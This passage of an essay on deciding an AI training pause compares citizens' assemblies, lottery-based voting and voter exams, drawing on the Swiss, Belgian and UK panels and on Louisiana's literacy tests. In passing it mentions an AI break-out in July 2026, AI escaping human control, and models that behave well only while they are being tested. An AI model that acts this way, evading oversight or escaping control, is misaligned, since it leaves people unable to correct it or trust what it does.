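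The organisers then drew 40 members by weighted lot, adjusting each volunteer's chance so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position. This partly corrected for who had volunteered. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the survey and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the members. The organisers did not weight the draw by people's opinions about AI. They suspected that the technical subject had put off some people who felt they knew too little about it.

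The members met over two weekends. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, explained how AI developed, how it works, and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security. On the second day the members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++, and began listing the issues that mattered most to them. They spent the second weekend cutting the list to five issues and writing 20 proposals. In total, they had less than two days of teaching. Pre-voters could spend more of their time learning, because they would not have to write the ballot.

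Loss of control was not one of the assembly's five issues, although 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer, 59%, were that concerned about job losses, yet the assembly made work one of its issues and proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. It came closest to addressing loss of control in the preamble to its proposals, where it called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on decisions that AI makes by itself.

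The choice of speakers may explain this, since the report does not list loss of control among the topics of the first day's talks. The members may also have preferred problems that Switzerland can do something about. Its government can retrain workers and open a federal AI office, as the assembly proposed, but it cannot stop an American company from training a model.

### Belgium, the United Kingdom and Ireland

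The table compares the Swiss assembly with two earlier ones.

| | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2024 | UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, from 177 volunteers | 60, from 1,170 volunteers | Members of the public from across England |
| Time | Four days over two weekends | Six days over three weekends | About a week |
| Briefers | Academics, an association and two members of parliament | More than 40 experts, largely from research, consulting and business | Experts, and speakers at public events on AI |
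| Task | Choose the main issues and propose measures | Describe how AI should develop in Europe | Make recommendations on AI |
| AI catastrophe | In the survey, but not among the five issues | Not among the nine key messages | Members followed a government summit on AI safety |
| What happened to the results | Organisers published them in February 2026 | An official promised to pass them to politicians | Members presented them at the end of the week |

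The Belgian government held its panel while Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union. According to the official report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 letters, and about 7% of recipients volunteered. That is nearly three times the Swiss rate, although the Belgians had to give up more days. A fee of €320, free childcare and hotel rooms for those who lived far away may have helped. Only three of the 60 members dropped out.

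The Belgian organisers left out explanations of how AI works because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They began the panel with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as medicine and defence. This is a reasonable way to find out what people want from AI, but it would be poor preparation for a vote on an AI pause, where voters would have to judge whether safeguards can work.

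Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that members received no briefing papers at the start, only a list of books, films and television series that included *Black Mirror*. The organisers later decided that members were too negative about AI and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly built support for policies the EU already had, which suited large technology companies.

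The members' own text only partly supports this conclusion. The members warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy, and they suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. According to a notice from the Press Club Brussels, EU policy also did not sufficiently address their concerns about deepfakes and the environment. But the change of speakers is worrying even if it had little effect on the result. Control of the briefing would matter much more in a binding vote.

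The UK panel probably heard the most about catastrophe. It met in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit, which was about the dangers of the most advanced models, and its members followed news from the summit. The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, as Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The Swiss assembly's first proposal to politicians was a new federal office. The two groups differed in other ways too, but the contrast in their recommendations fits the idea that an assembly's advice depends on what its members hear about in the week it meets.

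Some assemblies have a much narrower subject. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury made 25 recommendations. An Irish parliamentary committee has since called for a full citizens' assembly on AI. It repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

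Two events in 2026 can look like citizens' assemblies but did not choose their participants by lot. In March the University of Edinburgh held what it called a stakeholder assembly. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. One of their recommendations was a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI. In May California asked residents for their views on AI and jobs, and anyone could sign up. Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026) explain in *California wants to hear from you* that state agencies must use the findings "to the extent practicable". That requirement is firmer than the Belgian promise, but people who sign up for a consultation on AI are unlikely to resemble the public.

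### How far they test the lottery

None of these assemblies could bind a government. If their votes were binding, members might be more careful or more timid, and a company that stood to lose billions would try much harder to influence them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a body with real power. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. This is close to López-Guerra's lottery, though members would receive far more teaching than he suggests. But they would not decide whether companies may build more powerful AI systems.

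The assemblies also provide almost no evidence about competence. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel, but it covered attitudes, not facts. Members' average confidence that citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision for complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. Yet one member doubted that the panel knew enough to include a separate message on the economy, and another abstained from a vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. These two may have been right about themselves, but nobody checked whether the other members knew more.

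In Belgium, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members also said they had become more favourable to AI. Neither assembly had a comparison group, so some of the change might have come from the news or from using AI more often. The teaching probably had some effect, because the Norwegian deliberative polls, which had a control group, found a change in the same direction. But members had mostly discussed jobs, schools and deepfakes, and a week on loss of control might have made them less favourable to AI.

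Self-selection is the hardest problem to correct. In Switzerland, more than 97% of the people invited did not volunteer, and they may differ from the volunteers in ways that no survey recorded. The low Swiss volunteer rate doesn't show that a binding lottery would fail to recruit people, because more might accept if their vote counted, and a government could pay them well or make service compulsory, as it does for juries. The sampling error in a group of 40 matters less when the group is listing concerns than in a close vote.

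### Tasks that suit an assembly

Assemblies may be good at some decisions about AI and bad at others. In August 2026 a blogger, Xiyue, distinguished four tasks in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*:

- stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept
- working out what went wrong in a technical incident
- deciding how to respond to an emergency
- reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately

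Xiyue thinks assemblies suit the first and last of these tasks, because both depend on values and neither is urgent. Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents, which requires specialist knowledge and speed. They are too slow for emergencies, but they could set the limits of officials' powers beforehand.

This division is sensible, but there is little evidence that assemblies can do the first task. Xiyue's example is France's citizens' convention on climate, which worked out fair policies for reaching an existing long-term emissions target, whereas an assembly on AI would have to choose the target itself. None of the AI assemblies described here set an acceptable level of risk either.

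For the example vote on an AI pause, an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and how sure inspectors must be before training restarts. It might also let officials stop all training for 30 days after a break-out like the one in July 2026, but require elected politicians to approve any longer stop. Engineers would trace the fault. A year later, another assembly could ask whether officials had stayed within their powers and whether the independent body had approved the safeguards under pressure from a company.

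But the vote is not one of Xiyue's four tasks. To choose between keeping and ending the pause, people need an estimate of a danger that has not yet appeared, and such an estimate is neither a statement of values nor the diagnosis of an incident. An assembly could set a limit on the risk, but experts' estimates differ so widely that whoever chose the experts could still decide whether the pause continued.

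One alternative is López-Guerra's nomination lottery. Ireland did something similar when it held a citizens' assembly on abortion before putting the question to the whole electorate in the 2018 referendum.

### A risk that crosses borders

A national electorate is not well suited to deciding whether to end a pause on AI training. If American voters ended a pause and an AI then escaped human control, people in Kenya and Brazil would face the same danger without having had a vote. Companies elsewhere could also continue training while Americans kept the pause, so Americans would bear its drawbacks and might gain little safety.

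International bodies mostly represent governments. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where every country has an equal seat. Governments and the public may not want the same things from it. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). (The people and organisations that send submissions to the UN are not a random sample of the public either.)

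Organisers could draw one assembly from the whole world, hold many local assemblies and combine their results, or ask a smaller panel to review what each summit proposes. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing plans in 2026, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international talks. Local assemblies are cheaper and let people speak their own language, but whoever combines their conclusions could quietly drop the inconvenient ones. Members of a single world assembly would argue with each other directly. An assembly of 1,000 people, with seats allocated by population, would have about 40 Americans, 170 Chinese and one Swiss. The United States and China, the two countries most able to enforce its decision, would together have about a fifth of the seats and might well refuse to accept what the other members decided.

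Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such an assembly could help even without the power to enforce its decisions. They compare the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, where both sides do best by cooperating but each fears the other won't. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q expects 10q from slowing down. It should therefore slow down if q is above 60%, so each country needs a reason to trust the other.

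The argument depends on those values. If racing while the rival slowed down were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever it believed about the other, and trust would not help. Landemore and Tang think that value is too high for AI, because a temporary lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely would disagree, so the dispute about the size of the risk also arises between countries.

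Even if it is a stag hunt, a national lottery would give other countries only weak assurance. China might believe that this year's American pre-voters wanted a pause, but a later vote with different pre-voters could end it. A world assembly would not have to answer to either government, which might make its judgment easier for both to accept. But it would have to rely on inspectors to check laboratories in California and Beijing, and both governments would have to admit the inspectors. The Swiss survey suggests that people might not want to hand the question to an international body. Only 7% of respondents thought international organisations should have the main responsibility for governing AI, compared with 31% who chose their own government.

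## Who would write the exam or the briefing material

Whether the voters come from one country or the whole world, somebody has to decide what they need to know. Officials in the American South had that power for about 75 years and used it to keep black citizens from voting.

### How American voting tests worked

In 1890, Southern states began passing laws to suppress black voting. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington 2012) reports that seven of the eleven former Confederate states adopted literacy tests, which citizens had to pass to register to vote. The tests often required applicants to read or write out a section of the US Constitution. The written rules were the same for every race, but officials applied them more often and more strictly to black applicants.

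Louisiana's version, adopted in 1921, required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any clause in the state or federal constitution. The registrar, a local official who kept the list of voters, chose the clause and judged the answer. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), a federal district court gave two examples of clauses he might choose. One lets judges issue writs of mandamus, certiorari and quo warranto. The other says that every person has a natural right to worship God as their conscience dictates, which the court considered less technical but harder to interpret. On appeal in 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court called the requirement "not a test, but a trap" and struck it down, noting that registrars had failed black applicants far better educated than themselves.

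Registrars had mostly ignored this test for about thirty years, because the state had a more effective method. The Democratic Party allowed only white people to vote in its primaries, and whoever won the primary won the election. The Supreme Court banned white primaries in 1944, and by March 1956 the black share of Louisiana's registered voters had risen from 0.2% to about 15%. The legislature then created what became known as the Segregation Committee, which helped train registrars to preserve white control. Registrars in at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) started using the test. Black registration in those parishes fell from 25,361 to 10,351, while white registration rose.

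The test caused only part of this fall, because the committee and its allies also had thousands of black voters struck off the rolls. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) uses registration records to estimate the test's effect. Black registration rates dropped by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used it, and white rates hardly changed.

Losing the vote also cost black communities money. Cascio and Washington compared counties in the seven states with counties in southern states that had no literacy test, before and after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests. Over the next decade and a half, state grants per person rose 12.4% more in the average county that had lost its test than in a comparison county with the same share of black residents. Each additional ten percentage points in that share added a further 5%. Most of the grants paid for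 schools. The election of black politicians can't explain the increase, since few won office until much later. White politicians apparently had a new reason to care what black voters wanted. The data can't show whether the money reached black residents within each county, but an exam on AI could create a similar problem. If few warehouse workers passed, politicians would have less reason to help those who lost their jobs to AI.

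In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed North Carolina to require voters to read and write a section of the constitution in English, provided that officials treated all races alike. Congress then banned voting tests in most of the South through the Voting Rights Act of 1965, extended the ban to the whole country in 1970, and made it permanent in 1975. The ban covers any requirement that voters show knowledge of a particular subject. Brennan's exam would therefore be illegal throughout the United States, including the single state where he suggested trying it. Organisers of a lottery also could not turn away pre-voters who failed a test after the teaching. A lottery without a test would avoid this law, but it would take the vote from nearly everyone and would certainly end up in court.

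### What came from racism and what came from discretion

Much of this history depended on racist intent. Legislators wanted to preserve white control, and registrars accepted most white applicants on far easier terms. People who wrote an exam on AI might have no such aim. But any official who wanted a particular result would have been tempted to abuse Louisiana's test, because he could give some applicants easier clauses than others, reject any answer he chose, and expect no effective review.

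Even some of the white supremacists who wanted to stop black people from voting in Louisiana saw this danger. At the state's constitutional convention in 1898, a delegate criticised interpretation tests because they let a registrar admit or exclude anyone "at his own sweet will and pleasure". The convention instead set strict conditions for voting, with a "grandfather clause" that exempted men who could vote before 1867, along with their sons and grandsons.

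Written answers could bring that discretion back into an AI exam. If candidates had to explain why some researchers doubt that AI systems will try to preserve themselves, a marker would have to decide whether each explanation was good enough. A marker who fears AI may accept a clumsy summary of the case for worry and reject an equally clumsy summary of the case against it. Multiple-choice questions would remove the marker's discretion, but somebody would still choose the questions.

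Registrars ignored the test for thirty years, and it did little harm until the people in power had a reason to use it. If a country ran its exam fairly for ten years while the questions on the ballot were minor, that would be little evidence of how officials would behave before a vote on an AI pause, with billions of dollars at stake.

Literacy tests could keep black people from voting even when marked fairly. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its test. The county had given black children worse schools, so even impartial officials would have carried that disadvantage into elections. The district court in Louisiana also found that the mere existence of the test had discouraged black people from trying to register. An exam on AI would probably discourage people who expected to fail, and the failure figures would not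 include them.

### The argument from political capture

Many critics think that political capture, in which people who gain from a particular result control the test or the teaching, would ruin either design. Ilya Somin points out that a government would have to choose the exam questions, weight them and set the pass mark, and that it could abuse each of these powers to help its own supporters. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he makes much the same argument about the lottery, whose designers would choose the issues, the speakers and the rules of discussion. He adds that a slanted briefing would reach every pre-voter, whereas voters today do not all receive the same misinformation.

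In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons calls the abuse of an exam "selection capture". He contrasts it with the more familiar kind of capture, in which an interest group gets lawmakers to serve it at the public's expense. Well-informed voters should be better at noticing that kind. They might see that a safeguard on the ballot was so weak that it was really a favour to an AI company. But this advantage disappears if the company's political allies have decided who passes the exam.

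Gibbons thinks critics exaggerate how easy selection capture would be, because a government would face two obstacles. Courts might strike down a biased exam, as American courts have struck down some electoral districts drawn along racial lines. Opposition parties could also work out which questions were coming and teach their supporters the answers, or even pay them to learn.

Gibbons admits that both obstacles are weak. Judges may side with the government or decline to rule, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 when it decided that federal courts cannot judge whether districts favour one party too much. Teaching people is also harder than choosing questions that your own side can already answer. Suppose a country has 50 million government supporters and 50 million opponents, and 60% of the supporters but only 40% of the opponents can pass. Government supporters would then make up 60% of the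 electorate. To catch up, the opposition would have to teach ten million people, and the government's supporters could study too. Gibbons cites the political theorist Samuel Bagg, who worries that parties would turn to wealthy donors to pay for this; in a vote on AI, those donors might well be AI companies.

Gibbons's main conclusion is that political capture threatens many institutions besides exams. A government that can punish misinformation can use that power against its critics. One that controls immigration can admit people likely to vote for it, and one that sets taxes can drive its opponents out of the country. He does not think anyone has shown that exams are more open to abuse than these powers.

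This is a useful reply to anyone who would reject the exam because of any risk of abuse. But an exam gives unusual protection to whoever captures it, because the people harmed by a rigged exam are the ones who have lost their vote. Most of the people harmed when a government abuses its power to tax can still vote against it at the next election. A new set of exam questions could also change the electorate before the next vote, while changing it through immigration or taxes takes years.

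Brennan accepts in The National Interest that special interests would try to rig an epistocracy, but says they already try to rig democracies, and that we should ask which system works better despite this. López-Guerra thinks exams are as easy to bias as briefings, so the risk of capture is no reason to prefer a rival design to his own. He concedes that universal suffrage has an advantage in countries whose institutions could not control the bias.

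He is probably right that an exam and a briefing are equally easy to bias, but the effects would differ. A biased exam changes who votes, not what they think, so it can shift the result only as far as its questions separate one side from the other. A biased briefing can change the opinion of nearly everyone who hears it. But a briefing is easier to check while it is happening. If the sessions were televised, an AI safety researcher or a company engineer could point out a misleading claim before the vote, whereas people watching the exam-passers vote couldn't see who had been excluded.

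### Whether an honest author could find competent voters

Kogelmann sets political capture aside and argues that even honest experts could not write an exam that picks out competent voters. One of Brennan's bad juries convicts a man out of prejudice, so by Brennan's own standard a competent voter needs more than knowledge. Kogelmann lists five requirements:

1. reasoning well
2. knowing about current events
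3. knowing social science
4. knowing which policies are morally permissible
5. being motivated to vote for those policies

An exam can test the first three fairly directly. It can test the fourth roughly, by asking people to apply moral theories to particular cases. It can't test the fifth, because people with bad motives will lie. For instance, an engineer might know which AI safeguards fail but still vote to end a pause because she owns shares in an AI company.

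Examiners could look for a sign of good motives, such as volunteering. Kogelmann replies that the sign would become less reliable once it helped people to get a vote. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 800 of them have good motives. The government then makes volunteering a condition for voting, and another 3,000 people sign up, of whom 1,200 have good motives. The share of volunteers with good motives falls from 80% to 50%. People might volunteer for months to gain one vote among millions, even if that seems irrational. Kogelmann compares voters to sports fans, who spend a lot of time and money cheering for a team although their cheering hardly affects the score.

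Brennan thinks examiners needn't worry about voters' motives, because research shows that people mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country. Kogelmann found that many of the studies Brennan cites are about opinions, not votes. The studies suggest that self-interest explains little, but some find that party loyalty or racial prejudice explains more. Voting out of party loyalty is not selfish, but it is not necessarily moral either.

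A smaller electorate might make people vote more selfishly, since each vote would be more likely to decide the result. Kogelmann doubts this, citing an experiment in which a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the result was low enough for some otherwise selfish people to vote morally. Even in a lottery with 1,001 pre-voters, each vote would be far less likely than that to decide the result. But some pre-voters in a vote on AI would have their careers at stake, unlike the players in an experiment.

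Brennan could still say that an exam that removes ignorant voters is better than nothing. Kogelmann answers that a car with two faults is not safer than a car with five if the two faults cause more crashes. People who pass an exam might pursue shared interests at everyone else's expense. Groups that seldom vote have some protection today, because politicians know these groups could turn out in large numbers if angered. People who failed an exam would lose that protection.

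Kogelmann admits that nobody knows whether such an exam would produce more injustice than universal suffrage, so his conclusion that epistocracy "cannot be implemented" is too strong. He has shown that no exam can find perfectly competent voters, but courts have the same problem with jurors, and they manage by excluding people with obvious conflicts of interest. The organizers of a vote on AI could likewise exclude employees of AI companies. Excluding the companies' shareholders would be harder, since millions of people own shares in them through their pensions.

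Kogelmann exempts the enfranchisement lottery from his argument because it doesn't have to identify competent people. Some pre-voters would still have bad motives, but probably in the same proportion as among the public.

### Six possible authors

The people who know most about AI are often those who would gain or lose most from the vote. The table compares six possible authors for an exam or a briefing on the AI pause.

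| Author | What it knows | What it could gain | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature | How laws work, but usually little about AI | The majority could protect its policy and favour its supporters | Courts, and voters at the next election if they still have a vote |
| A government AI institute | The results of its own tests, and whatever companies share | A bigger budget if people see AI as dangerous, or the favour of ministers who want growth | The legislature, courts and outside scientists |
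| Academics | Published research, but few companies' internal results | Grants, reputation and support for their own theories | Academics who disagree with them |
| AI companies | More than anyone else about their own models | Permission to keep training | Regulators, outside evaluators and former employees |
| A citizens' jury | What ordinary people find confusing, and what a pause would cost them | Little as a group, although members have their own jobs and opinions | A second jury, or experts who check its facts |
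| An AI system | A vast range of published writing, including its mistakes | Its developer could gain from more training | People who check its drafts against the sources |

AI companies have the most useful evidence and the clearest reason to present it selectively. OpenAI could write a briefing that was entirely true but didn't tell pre-voters that outsiders had not verified its security fixes. Companies' interests can also conflict. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause that stopped its rivals from getting further ahead.

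Safety researchers could write the material instead, but their jobs and grants depend on people taking the danger seriously. Most have far less money at stake than the companies do, and their convictions may matter more. A researcher who has warned about extinction for ten years would find it hard to write a question whose correct answer made extinction seem less likely. She might unintentionally leave out the best sceptical arguments because she found them unconvincing. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI to cure diseases would have the same problem with arguments for the danger.

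A government institute would depend less on either side, but ministers who had promised an AI boom could cut its budget or replace its director. Although a legislature has the best democratic credentials, its incentives are probably the worst, because Somin's argument applies to it directly.

An AI system could draft thousands of questions in an afternoon, and people might trust it because it has no job to lose. But voters would then be relying on an AI system to tell them whether AI systems are safe. The company that trained it could also have introduced a slant that would be hard to see in any one question. Using systems from several companies would help only if they did not share the same errors, and they are trained on much of the same text.

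No single author on this list would be satisfactory, so it makes more sense to divide the work. A citizens' jury could decide which subjects voters need to understand. Academics who disagree about the risk could then write the material, and companies would have to hand over relevant test results and be penalized for hiding any. A court or another independent body could hear complaints before the vote. Whoever chose the academics would still have a lot of power, but no single group could slant the whole process without others having a chance to notice.

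### Letting citizens choose the standard

In The National Interest, Brennan suggests that all citizens could instead vote on a definition of political competence, or on the exam itself, and that the winning version would determine who may vote for president. This responds to what Landa and Pevnick (2019) call the disagreement objection, which concerns disagreement over which citizens are better judges. A vote would give everyone an equal say in how to settle the disagreement, though it would not end it.

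A critic can reply that the proposal leads to a regress. If the public is competent to choose the exam, it is hard to see why it isn't also competent to choose the president. If the public isn't competent to choose the exam, a smaller group must choose it, and somebody must first decide who belongs to that group, which raises the same problem again.

Brennan answers that people have good general standards for a president but are bad at applying them to real candidates. He also thinks defining competence is much easier than choosing between free trade and protectionism, which requires social science that most voters lack.

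These answers are reasonable for ordinary elections. You can know that a surgeon needs to understand anatomy without being able to tell which of two surgeons is better. The answers are less convincing for AI, because someone who has never heard that a model might behave well only while people are testing it would not think to put that on the exam.

People would also quickly work out which definition helped their side. Groups that wanted a pause would campaign for questions about loss of control, and companies for questions about how models are built or what AI does for the economy. If citizens understood this, they would choose an exam based on their view of the pause, so the whole public would in effect have decided on the pause before the exam-passers voted. If they didn't, the better-funded campaign could win the vote on the pause by winning a dull-looking vote about exam questions.

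If citizens voted on the standard several years earlier, it would be harder to predict whom each definition would favour, but AI changes so quickly that the standard might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Citizens could instead approve a general principle, for example that voters should understand the main arguments on both sides. A principle would last longer, but someone would still have to turn it into questions.

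### Two existing expert bodies

Governments have already chosen experts to summarise the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report began after Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of a panel that advises on drafts, but independent experts write the report and control its content. The report does not recommend particular policies, and where experts disagree it describes the disagreement.

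This would be a good starting point for a briefing. But Bengio has often warned that AI could cause human extinction, so people who doubt this might not trust a text produced under his direction, even if it treated their views fairly. Also, a pre-voter who is told that experts disagree still doesn't know whether they are split evenly or nineteen out of twenty are on one side.

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, instead sets up a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce its rules on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The panel can also alert them to models that may pose serious risks. Experts apply as individuals, and the European Commission selects them for up-to-date knowledge and independence from companies that provide AI. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests.

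These rules would keep a company's employees from writing the briefing, but they would also exclude the people who had watched the models being trained. A declaration of interests covers jobs and shares, but not whether someone is convinced that AI will kill everyone or that it will cure cancer. The Commission enforces the law and also selects the experts who advise on it, so a government that copied this model could choose experts who share its views. One remedy would be to let supporters and opponents of the pause each nominate half of the panel.

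### Safeguards and their limits

Rival teams would apply the same idea to the exam. One would want to keep the pause and the other to end it, and a question would go in only if both accepted it. This should block questions that use one side's jargon or assume its conclusions. But each team could also block questions about any fact that hurt its case. The team that wanted to end the pause would reject a question about whether outsiders had verified OpenAI's fixes, and the other would reject one about medicines the pause had delayed. The exam might end up fair to both sides but almost useless. A briefing avoids this problem because each team can write its own half, although nobody would speak for people who agreed with neither team.

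Authors could also publish every question and answer some months before the exam. A Louisiana registrar could not have surprised an applicant with an obscure clause if the state had published the clauses and accepted answers in advance. Journalists and judges could look for errors, and opposition parties could more easily prepare their supporters. But people could pass by memorising answers they did not understand, and the side with more money could pay for more coaching. Publishing the questions only after the exam would prevent this, but the vote might be over before anyone proved that a question was unfair.

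A computer could draw each citizen's questions at random from a large bank, so that no official could choose hard ones for people he disliked. Louisiana adopted something similar in 1962. Applicants drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions, and had to answer four correctly. Luck matters on a test this short. If questions come at random from a large bank, someone who can answer three-quarters of the bank would fail a six-question test about 17% of the time. With 60 questions and the same pass mark of two-thirds, she would fail about 5% of the time. But a longer test would not correct a slanted bank. If 70% of the bank's questions favour one side, about 42 of her 60 questions will too.

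A random draw can also preserve an older injustice. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the 21 parishes could not use the 1962 test until they had made everyone register again, though it did not rule on whether the test itself was fair. Without re-registration, most white voters would never have had to draw a card, because they had already registered under easier rules. An AI exam would have the same fault if people who had passed an easy early version kept their vote while newcomers had to pass a harder one.

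Finally, examiners could look for questions that predict opinions. They would try out the exam on volunteers, ask them about the pause, and compare supporters and opponents who had the same total score. The results might look like this:

| Question | Correct among supporters of the pause | Correct among opponents with the same total score |
|---|---|---|
| What does "instrumental convergence" mean? | 75% | 50% |
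| Does the White House accord force companies to accept audits? | 61% | 60% |
| How does a language model produce its answers? | 55% | 70% |

The first and third questions seem to favour one side, so examiners might remove them. Examiners commonly look for questions that are unfair to women or ethnic minorities in this way, but opinions differ from sex and ethnicity because knowledge can change them. If learning about instrumental convergence leads people to support a pause, a question about it will predict support even though nobody slanted it, and removing the question would mean the exam no longer tests something voters have good reason to know.

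The check can also miss an exam that is slanted throughout, because it compares each question with the others. Suppose every question is easier for supporters of the pause by the same amount. Supporters and opponents with equal total scores would then do equally well on each question, and the examiners would find nothing wrong. Yet 70% of supporters might pass and only 40% of opponents, which would turn an evenly divided public into an electorate with 64% in favour of the pause. Examiners would notice the gap if they compared pass rates, but they could not tell from those rates whether the exam was biased or the supporters knew more.
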